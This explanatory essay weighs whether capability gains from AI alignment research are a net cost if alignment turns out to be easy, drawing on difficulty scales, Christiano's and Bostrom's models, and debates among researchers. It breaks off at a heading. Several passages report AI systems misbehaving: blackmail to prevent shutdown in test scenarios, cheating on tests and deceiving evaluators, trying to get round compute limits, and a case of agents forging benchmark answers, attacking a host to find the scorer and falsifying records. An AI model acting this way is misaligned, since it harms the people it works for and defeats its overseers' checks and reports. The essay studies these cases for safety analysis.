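# Capability gains from alignment research as a cost if alignment is easy

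## What alignment research, capability gains and easy worlds are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Researchers do it mainly to reduce the risk that a powerful system pursues goals nobody wanted. Some of their results also make AI systems more capable or easier to sell, which can bring powerful AI sooner. Whether the research is worth doing despite this depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, there may be little risk for the research to reduce, but the capability gains remain.

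### What alignment researchers do

Some alignment researchers develop training methods, which change how a model behaves. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Developers have since added narrower fixes. In test scenarios, several leading models of 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Jan Leike, who heads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes the fix in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team wrote some example data, practice scenarios and data for the model that assigns rewards, then trained on all of it. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of this behaviour was essentially zero.

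Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained neural networks. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this work to code review, because the aim is to turn the network back into algorithms that a person can read and then check them for unsafe parts. Early work found readable circuits in vision models. Later work found a mechanism in small language models that seems to drive much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The safety case for interpretability is that a model that passes every behavioural test may be aligned or may be pretending to be, and only examining its internals is likely to show which.

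Evaluations are tests of what a model does or can do. In automated auditing, an AI agent is given a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this the best available measure of alignment but a very imperfect one, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's staff found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned, which is some evidence that its good scores were not only a result of recognising them.

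### How safety research adds to capabilities

A capabilities spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how fast they are developed, that results from safety research. It can happen in three ways.

The most direct capability gain is that the model gets better at tasks. Abilities that improve performance on most tasks, such as reasoning, knowledge and planning, are usually called general capabilities. One measure of an improvement in them is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Process-oriented learning is a plausible source of such gains. It rewards a model for sound steps instead of right results, and Anthropic lists it as safety research because people can follow and check the steps. Anthropic also says it is often a better way to learn than trial and error. If that is right, it also makes models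 more capable. A lot of alignment training doesn't improve general capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The best methods reduced the faults substantially and left general capabilities largely unchanged.

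A model can also become more useful, meaning worth more to its users, while its general capabilities stay the same. A model that knows a great deal but ignores instructions or insults customers is hard to sell. Training that corrects this behavior brings in revenue and investment that can pay for the next, larger model. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) reports a blunter version of this argument from a current debate among safety researchers, that everyday alignment work speeds developers up because they cannot release a model until they have aligned it to some degree.

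The last way alignment research can increase capabilities is through other people learning its ideas and reusing them. Nate Soares, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, expects this of interpretability. In *quick takes on ai is easy to control* (2023) he predicts that researchers who understand networks better will see where present designs are wasteful, and so learn how to build much more capable ones, before anyone learns how to align them. The discoveries could also come in the opposite order. Training methods spread in the same way. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback based on written principles, reduced the need for human feedback. Anthropic cited it as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research.

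Anthropic's own sorting of its research shows how awkward the boundary is. The company uses three categories:

- Capabilities research makes systems better at any sort of task, for instance by making language models more efficient. Anthropic generally does not publish it, so as not to speed up progress elsewhere.
- Alignment capabilities research develops new ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF, Constitutional AI and debate (in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge) belong here.
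- Alignment science tests whether systems really are aligned and how far the training methods will carry over to stronger ones. Interpretability and most evaluations belong here.

Anthropic compares the last two to the blue and red teams of a security exercise, one building defences and the other looking for weaknesses in them.

RLHF sits in the middle category although it also earns money, and safety researchers have long argued over whether it was safety research at all. Anthropic holds that it was. It argues that Constitutional AI, AI-written evaluations and the company's work on debate all grew out of RLHF, that RLHF makes models honest and correctable enough to help with alignment research, and that showing aligned models are worth more to customers may persuade other developers to spend more on safety. The last reason counts commercial value as part of the benefit, although the opposing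 view regards it as the cost. The categories also sort projects by the researchers' aims rather than by later effects, so a project can belong squarely to alignment science and still have a large capabilities spillover.

### Easy, medium and hard worlds

Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so researchers reason about several possibilities, which they often call worlds. *Core views on AI safety* describes three. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient, so safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and developers must not build very advanced AI.

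The terms easy, medium and hard world make similar distinctions. In an easy world, existing or simple techniques can make very capable AI do what its developers intend. In a medium world, alignment is achievable, but only with substantial further research. In a hard world, foreseeable research does not achieve it in time. This is slightly broader than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario because it includes cases where alignment is possible in principle but the solution comes too late.

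AI would still pose risks in an easy world. Anthropic expects the main ones to be deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. It says the stakes of its own work would be much lower in such a world, though it expects that work to speed up beneficial uses of AI. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look exactly like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

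*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides possible worlds more finely, ranking them by the least demanding technique that would be enough to align AI. The revised version, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), groups the levels into the three bands shown here.

| Band | Level | What is enough to align very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | Ordinary training, without plainly bad goals |
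| Easy | 2 | RLHF, applied diligently |
| Easy | 3 | Constitutional AI |
| Medium | 4 | Scalable oversight: AI help in supervising work that unaided people cannot judge |
| Medium | 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants |
| Medium | 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability |
| Medium | 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems |
| Hard | 8 | Theory that explains in advance how models will generalise |
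| Hard | 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| Hard | 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

The levels are in order but not evenly spaced, and later techniques build on earlier ones. "Enough" could mean that a technique keeps working however intelligent the system becomes. Less ambitiously, it could mean that the technique works on systems strong enough to reduce the danger from unaligned AI, for example by doing alignment research or improving cyberdefence. Someone who thinks RLHF is enough in the second sense may well doubt that it is enough in the first.

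At level 1, alignment comes by default. Models pose no significant risk as developers scale them up, unless someone trains them for risky behaviour or gives them a clearly bad goal, such as making money unconditionally. Even superhuman systems do what their rewards or instructions imply on a commonsense reading. The remaining risks are misuse and recklessness in choosing what to train for.

At level 2, crude instructions and hand-written reward rules are no longer enough. Developers have to guide the model with human feedback across a wide range of situations, so that it also behaves well in unusual cases. This works if done diligently, possibly because models naturally tend towards honesty and towards the goals people give them. In that case, they would learn simple, obedient strategies even where another strategy would earn more reward. The remaining danger is as much economic as technical,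 since companies may still train widely used systems on crude stand-ins for what people want.

At level 3, human feedback alone is too unclear and provides too little information, so developers must add feedback from AI systems that simulate human judgement to cover the cases people miss.

Failures at all three levels involve no deception. The model learns a goal close to the right one, or exploits a badly written objective without trying to hide it. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of an autonomous research system that tried to get round limits on its computer use and download unauthorised software. Its objective rewarded finished research but set no limit on resources. The system didn't exploit blind spots in its supervision, and people caught it. As in high-stakes debugging, developers can usually fix such faults with quick patches if they apply them consistently and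 progress is not too fast for them to keep up. This approach stops working from level 4 onwards, because a model that earns perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear.

The differences between levels within the easy band matter to a funder nearly as much as the boundary between easy and harder levels. At level 1, RLHF was never necessary for safety. At level 2, RLHF is all that safety requires, but someone had to invent it and it must be applied carefully. At level 3, stopping at RLHF would have left dangerous gaps. So "alignment is easy" can mean that no alignment research was needed, or that the necessary research is already complete. Anthropic leans towards the second meaning when it writes that its alignment capabilities work may be its most important research if safety proves quite tractable.

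Researchers disagree about which of these worlds we are in, even when they agree that present models behave fairly well. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that heavier training has made models better at following their developers' intent and that existing tools will probably suffice, though he is "not fully convinced". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks this evidence misses the hard part. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, observes that people could still check what models were doing, and that developers had done little training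 on long real-world tasks, the kind he most expects to produce power-seeking systems that hide their aims. Leike, more optimistic than ever, grants that this is alignment "on easy mode", but expects AI researchers of roughly human ability to work out the rest. Researchers still disagreed as much late in 2026. In an August debate, written up in *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), the veteran pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*.

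### The argument under examination

The marginal safety benefit of a piece of research is how much it reduces risk, given what everyone else will do. Acceleration is how much sooner, in days or weeks, an action makes powerful AI arrive. Replaceability is the extent to which others would soon have made the same advance anyway. Replaceability affects both other quantities. If companies would have perfected a training method for commercial reasons, a safety researcher who does so first adds less safety and causes less acceleration.

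Much of the recent criticism of alignment research assumes that alignment is hard. Halberstadt reports the complaint that everyday alignment techniques are unlikely to work on superintelligence, so they speed up the leading developers without making anyone safer, and they make a warning shot less likely. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* similarly says that a technique that proves insufficient will, at worst, advance capabilities while concealing misbehaviour. The argument from easy worlds is also critical of alignment research, but it assumes that alignment is easy and does not depend on the techniques failing.

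If existing or simple techniques are enough to align very capable AI, one more piece of alignment research adds little or no safety, but any capability gains it produces still make powerful AI arrive sooner. The world would then be better off without that research.

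## Checking what safety benefit is left if alignment is easy

The argument from easy worlds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In an easy world, one more piece of alignment research adds no safety.
2. The research makes powerful AI arrive sooner.
3. It is bad for powerful AI to arrive sooner.
4. So, in an easy world, the research does more harm than good.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold. How much sooner AI arrives has to be measured, and people who think alignment is easy disagree about whether an earlier arrival is bad at all. The claim that the research adds no safety is true of only some research, though it looks more secure than the other premises because it seems to follow from what "easy" means. Whether it is true of a given piece of research depends on which techniques already exist, when someone makes the judgement and which risks they count.

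### Subtracting the cost of acceleration

The comparison behind the argument is a subtraction:

net value = safety benefit − (acceleration × cost per week)

A project's net value is its marginal safety benefit minus the harm from making powerful AI arrive earlier. Both need the same unit, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk. For example, using invented figures, if a project has a safety benefit of 0.02 points and brings powerful AI forward by half a week, and each week adds 0.01 points of risk, its net value is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015 points. If alignment is easy and the safety benefit is zero, the net value is −0.005 points.

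Paul Christiano has suggested a similar expression, safety progress minus X times the acceleration, where X is the amount of safety progress that would offset one unit of acceleration. He offered it as an alternative to judging research by the ratio of its safety gains to its capability gains. The ratio ranks a project with one unit of safety and no capabilities above a project with ten units of safety and one of capabilities, but Christiano prefers the second project. If one unit of capabilities counts as one unit of acceleration, his expression also ranks the second project higher as long as X is below nine.

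However, his first term is progress, which does not always reduce risk. Researchers can make a lot of progress on a problem that would never have caused a catastrophe, or that an older technique already handles, and the easy-world argument is about this kind of research.

### Which techniques count as given

If alignment is easy, the safety benefit of a piece of research depends on whether its results are among the techniques that are enough to align AI. The table applies this test to the three easy levels in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* and leaves out some smaller benefits that remain at every level.

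| If this is enough | RLHF research | Constitutional AI research | Later alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: ordinary training | Adds no safety | Adds no safety | Adds no safety |
| Level 2: RLHF | Makes alignment succeed | Adds no safety | Adds no safety |
| Level 3: Constitutional AI | Lays the basis for Constitutional AI | Makes alignment succeed | Adds no safety |

At level 1, the premise is true of the whole history of alignment training, so RLHF had no safety benefit to offset whatever acceleration it caused. At level 2, alignment would not have succeeded without RLHF research, unless somebody else had invented the method in time. The safety benefit of RLHF then offsets its spillover and could be far larger, and only the research that came afterwards is redundant.

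It is therefore inconsistent to say that alignment turned out to be easy because RLHF worked, and also that RLHF research did net harm because alignment was easy. The second claim depends on the solution being complete without RLHF, which contradicts the first claim that RLHF was part of it.

The same ambiguity explains an apparent conflict with *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which describes some strategies as strongly beneficial and even necessary if alignment is easy but dangerous if it is hard. If RLHF is the easy solution, developers must have it and use it, but there may still be little point in looking for something better.

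Some people who expect alignment to be easy also equate alignment research with capabilities research. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker writes that alignment research "is simply capabilities research", because the same techniques make a model capable and make it do what people want. He compares it to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When they find that metal fatigue in an engine caused an accident, regulators require inspections for it, and everyone moves on to the next fault. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs.

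This analogy gives the first premise less support than it seems to. Aeroplanes are safe because people did all that work, and crashes would return if the work stopped. If AI is similar, alignment "by default" already includes much patching and testing, which adds safety even though it also improves the product. Decker was arguing against a proposal to pause AI development while researchers study alignment, and he doubts that anyone can align a technology before it exists. His reasoning supports the premise for theory done far ahead of real systems, but not for work on the faults of present ones.

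### The whole field and the next project

Alignment research as a whole may have a large benefit while the next project has almost none. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects existing tools to be enough, holds both views. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He has also said that alignment would be in terrible shape if everyone working on it quit, and that Anthropic's researchers should carry on. He claims that the current level of effort is enough, so an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere.

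A funder deciding whether to support one more project needs the marginal figure, while someone deciding whether to close the field needs the total. The first premise is plausible as a claim about the next project, but outside level 1 it is implausible as a claim about the whole field.

Because of replaceability, even work on a technique that the world needs can have little marginal benefit. At level 2, RLHF has to be ready by the time powerful AI arrives. If a commercial developer would have perfected it three years later, and powerful AI was still ten years away, it would have been ready in time anyway. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed a rule that accounts for this, which is that researchers should work on methods that go beyond the present margin of safety research, would otherwise be neglected, and would reduce risk in at least some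 scenarios.

It also matters when the judgement is made. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. OpenAI's first project with human feedback was surprisingly successful, but a prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and the company's first full project with language models took until 2019. Nobody at the start could have counted RLHF as a technique that was already available. Christiano did not assume it would be enough, either. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and worked on RLHF partly so that he and others could study and fix them.

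If level 1 is true, that research brought no safety through alignment, even if it was sensible to do. A historian adding up the effects of RLHF should use what people know now, but should judge the decision to fund it by what people could have known in 2017.

Something similar happened in 2025, over months instead of years. Developers had begun to use far more reinforcement learning, and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Leike recounts in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo, but by January 2026, after simple interventions had proved very effective, he thought the memo had aged badly. A funder who turned down work on these faults in early 2025 on the grounds that alignment is easy would have lacked much of the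 best evidence for that view, because it came later from the success of such work.

Funders today are in the same position with the next generation of models. They can assign a high probability to alignment being easy and factor that into their decisions, but they can't set the safety benefit to zero as if they already knew it was easy.

### Benefits that remain when the techniques exist

Even if the necessary techniques already exist, funding one more project can have some safety benefit.

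Developers still have to apply the techniques properly. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that recklessness and poor oversight are more prominent dangers at the easy levels. A powerful system with a plainly oversimplified objective could still cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. Anthropic removed most of it before release, but a more hurried developer could have released the model as it was.

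In an ordinary test in July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on a hacking benchmark that contained some impossible questions. About 1,200 of the agents set up a shared message board and worked out how to forge answers. Several hundred then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the code of the program that would score them. Part of the cause was a badly built test, which careful developers can avoid. But dozens of agents also falsified records of what they had done, whereas the failures at the easy levels of the difficulty scale involve no deception. The case is therefore a reason to value careful work if alignment is easy, and also some evidence that alignment is harder than that.

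Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that "we could still fail" even if alignment is easy, though he thinks that would be embarrassing and doesn't expect it. In the easy case, developers only need to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. Hubinger uses a chart by Olah that puts this case at the level of building a steam engine, and harder cases at the level of the Apollo programme or settling whether P equals NP. Even in the easy case, a company might know exactly how to align its next model and skip part of the work because a competitor is close behind. It might also find that a method needs adjusting for the new model and run out of time.

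Others put more weight on this danger. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but will not happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for other catastrophic risks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability, so he is not describing a world where alignment is easy, but his point about effort applies wherever success depends on developers doing work they could skip.

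New alignment techniques do little about this kind of failure. Research helps more if it makes known techniques cheaper and faster to use, or makes it obvious when a developer has not used them. A commenter on *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of Constitutional AI, which is more complicated than RLHF but may not be much harder for a company to adopt, because AI systems do part of the work.

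Alignment could fail even if it is easy, so research can still add some safety, though perhaps not enough to justify a particular project. Suppose the chance of failing at an easy alignment problem is 1 per cent, and a project removes one thousandth of that risk. The benefit is 0.001 percentage points. With the invented figures used earlier, the harm from acceleration is 0.005 points, so the project does more harm than good. It would have to remove one two-hundredth of the risk to break even.

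Alignment research also reduces everyday harms. Anthropic expects its alignment work to do this even in the optimistic scenario, and lists toxicity, bias, unreliability, dishonesty and sycophancy among the faults that models already have. Counting only catastrophic risk leaves this benefit out. But the same change often produces both the benefit and the spillover. For example, a model that stops making confident false statements misleads fewer people, so more businesses will pay for it.

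Preventing misuse is a larger benefit. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the risk of people misusing an aligned AI does not depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse makes up a bigger share of the total risk if alignment is easy. Research that helps models refuse to assist with a biological weapon, and resist attempts to trick them into it, keeps its full benefit against misuse in that case. But research that makes models follow instructions more faithfully also makes them more useful to people with bad intentions. Decker, who expects alignment by default, thinks that if AI did destroy humanity, it would be because people had directed it to.

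The remaining benefit is evidence that alignment is easy. Nobody knows this at the start, and Anthropic says that developers should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until they have sufficient evidence that it isn't. Good evidence would let developers drop unnecessary precautions and let funders move money to work on misuse or the economic effects of AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano makes getting such evidence part of his case for having built RLHF. He argues that much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if learning from human feedback needed impractical amounts of data, and that the way to find out was to try it.

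The value of this evidence depends on how well it separates worlds where alignment is easy from worlds where it is hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger reports that in early 2024 he gave a 5–10 per cent chance that scaling up the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, after developers had scaled it up much further, he had cut that to 1–5 per cent. But he had put a larger risk, 20–25 per cent, on long real-world training, which developers had barely begun, so that estimate was still largely untested.

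Developers also can't tell how far to trust good scores on cheap tests unless they already know how difficult alignment is. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, good scores for truthfulness and high rates of refusing dangerous requests are sufficient evidence at the easy levels of difficulty, but at the hard levels even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability could give false reassurance. Evidence is therefore most valuable when it comes from research that could give a different result if alignment were hard. Another round of tests that models would pass either way adds very little, and further evidence adds nothing once people know the answer or no decision depends on it.

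### Why a hard world can be worse

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* takes almost the opposite view to the easy-world argument. It holds that the tension between alignment and capabilities grows as alignment gets harder, and is absent at low levels of difficulty. Improving a technique that is too weak for the problem can hide misbehaviour while adding capabilities. If RLHF is enough, the good behaviour is genuine, so improving RLHF does not hide misbehaviour.

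That is a good answer to objections to the techniques an easy world needs, but it doesn't cover research that goes further than necessary. At level 2, a new method for supervising superhuman systems gives nobody false confidence, but it isn't needed, and any acceleration it causes still counts against it if an earlier arrival is bad. The easy-world argument is right about this problem, but its conclusion is too broad.

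If alignment is hard, the project adds as little safety as it would at level 1. A better version of RLHF does not achieve alignment if that requires a theory nobody will complete in time. The project also causes the same acceleration as at level 1, but each week of acceleration can do more damage.

One reason is that the lost weeks may have been useful. Some research can't be sped up by adding people, because each step depends on the last. If the remaining steps take eight years and powerful AI is nine years away, bringing AI forward by two years means the research won't finish in time. Governments may also need the time to agree on a halt. A technique that hides misalignment makes it less likely that anyone will ask for one, so its safety benefit may be negative. If each week of acceleration lowers the chance of success by 0.03 percentage points in a world where alignment is hard, instead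 of 0.01, the example project's half-week lowers it by 0.015 points. That is three times as much as before, without counting any effect of false confidence.

This does not hold in every hard world. If alignment is impossible and nobody will ever stop building AI, extra weeks delay the catastrophe without making it any less likely. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that an insufficient technique can still be worth working on if nobody else would develop it, or if researchers must master it before they can reach a stronger one. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, like Anthropic, credits RLHF with preparing the way for methods such as debate. That preparation is most valuable in a medium world, where the later methods can succeed.

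If alignment is easy, the lost weeks weren't needed to solve it. Any harm from an earlier arrival must then come from something else, such as misuse or economic change too fast for people to adjust to.

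## Deciding whether faster AI progress is a cost when alignment is easy

The third premise of the easy-world argument is that it is bad for powerful AI to arrive sooner. If alignment is easy, whether this is true depends on how much harm people can do or suffer with aligned AI, and how much good it would do them.

A spillover can make AI arrive earlier without making the transition faster. If it brings every later step forward by one week, the world has one week less to prepare, but the steps still follow each other at the same pace. Many warnings about speed are about that pace, so they count against a spillover only if it makes the transition itself faster or if somebody would have used the lost week to prepare.

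### Harms that alignment does not prevent

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. On their conservative assumptions, this would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. They expect AI research capability to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. If a century of progress did take only a decade, lawmakers and institutions would have about a tenth of the usual time to respond to each new technology.

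Some of these technologies are weapons. Cheaper gene synthesis would let more people make engineered pathogens. Drone swarms already cost less to build than to defend against, and a much larger industrial base could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. Even defences can be dangerous, because a military power that expects its rivals to develop effective missile defence may feel pressure to strike first. Alignment does little to prevent any of this if the people instructing the AI want the weapons. Protection comes from things like stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens, which take time to build.

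Better alignment can even worsen the danger of concentrated power. Dictators now need soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides, but AI that obeyed a ruler would remove this check. Small leads could also become overwhelming. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example of an economy whose growth keeps speeding up, a country one period ahead of its rival on the same growth curve is about 20 times richer than the rival after one period and about 150 times richer after two.

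MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that we need not prepare for problems that will come late, such as advanced nanotechnology, because aligned superintelligence could solve them for us. But somebody could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the stronger systems that came afterwards. Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence can help. The United States and China might agree in advance to share the benefits, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. In cases like these, losing a week of preparation can do lasting harm even though the AI is aligned.

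Job losses could also weaken people's political power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. The companies that gain can use their money to influence policy, which makes the process harder to reverse.

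In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy through redistribution or ownership of capital but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to keep people from losing influence.

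This is a good reason to doubt that an easy world is safe, but a weaker reason to want an extra week. Without a plan, people would lose just as much influence a week later. The delay helps if somebody uses it to make a plan or carry one out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If the disruption delayed AI development, it would offset some of the time lost to a spillover.

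Racing between companies or states could add to all these dangers. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states competing to deploy a technology that endangers both. They examine how the states' willingness to cut corners depends on their relative knowledge, their hostility, and how much performance they must give up for safety. Easy alignment should reduce that performance loss, but it may also remove a reason to stop racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms advancing under a shared risk of disaster. The firms kept racing forever when the risk was low, but a high risk ruled this out.

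The effect of a spillover on a race also depends on who gets to use it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, an advance that only the leader can use may make its rivals more reckless. Publishing the advance helps the rivals catch up, but it shrinks the lead that a careful developer could have used to take precautions. The experiment was a simplified game, so it cannot show which effect is larger among real companies.

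### Benefits that arrive sooner

If alignment is easy, faster AI progress also brings medicines, higher incomes and help with other problems sooner. Anthropic expects its own alignment work to speed up these benefits. But it also says that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries instead of years or decades, and that rapid changes to employment and power could themselves be catastrophic.

Wealth can make the world safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues similarly that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raises near-term risk. In his view, the world is rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so it should get through this period quickly.

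The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a detailed case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

His basic model counts the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch is better than no launch when:

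(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

These limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. If a later launch is also possible in the model, safety work reduces the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk saves more expected years of life than are lost to those deaths. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

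| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 8.2 months |
| 20% | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

If alignment is easy and other dangers are small, the top row applies. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent and a year's wait lowers it by a tenth. Waiting reduces everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but in the model about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. In another version of the model, people can speed up the years before superintelligence exists. At 1 per cent risk, the best choice is to skip those years entirely, whether they would have lasted five, ten or twenty. On these assumptions, a capabilities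 spillover is a benefit.

In the model, everyone has the same constant chance of dying, one in 40 a year. With 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about 8 billion, the actual figure is nearer one in 130, because most people alive today are not close to death. The model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay by about a factor of three. Correcting this does not change the answer in the example above, since 0.8 per cent is still much more than 0.1 per cent.

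Uncertainty makes a bigger difference. In a version with safety tests, decision-makers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Even if the true risk is 1 per cent, the expected wait under the best policy is zero to 1.6 years after the technology is ready, depending on the scenario. If alignment is easy but people don't know it, they would have good reason to take this time.

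The model also leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction and future people counted. The model also omits the possibility that everyone survives under a permanent dictatorship. The 1 per cent row is relevant only if the total risk, including war and engineered pandemics as well as misalignment, is that low.

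Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly towards the capability and be prepared to slow down just before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Whether delay now means faster change later

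A week of delay today may delay powerful AI by less than a week. Paul Christiano argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then changed their minds more suddenly, so spending would have grown more slowly at first and faster later. Such a delay builds up an overhang, which is unused potential that causes rapid progress once somebody uses it.

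Christiano would rather have powerful AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because at $1 billion developers could still quickly increase their spending tenfold. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

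A similar argument applies to software. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting very rapid AI progress earlier could reduce its peak speed. If developers find better algorithms now, fewer improvements will be left to find when AI begins to improve itself, so progress will run into the limits of available computing power sooner. The transition would start earlier but take longer, giving people more time to respond and to use good AI advice. If alignment is easy and the main danger is change too fast for institutions, a spillover could therefore be beneficial.

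Whether faster progress now makes the later transition smoother depends on how the spillover affects the overhang of unused potential. Research that shows what existing models can already do uses up some of this overhang. If it also attracts investment in new chips, it adds to the computing power available for the next stage. Progress could then be faster both now and later, bringing the downsides of speed without a smoother transition.

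The main reply, from Nate Soares, is that the scarce resource is time for research steps that must be done in sequence. In his simplified example, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work. Many people can do 900 of those in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each. A rush of interest near the end would add researchers, but they could not shorten those four tasks.

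If alignment is easy, alignment research doesn't need the extra years that slower AI progress would allow, but other work may. For example, governments have to draft a treaty, negotiate it, and then train inspectors to enforce it, and each step has to wait for the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed up such processes dramatically. Faster AI progress could help governments that will act only after seeing what AI can do, because they would start sooner, while leaving less time for governments that have already begun.

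### Risk compensation

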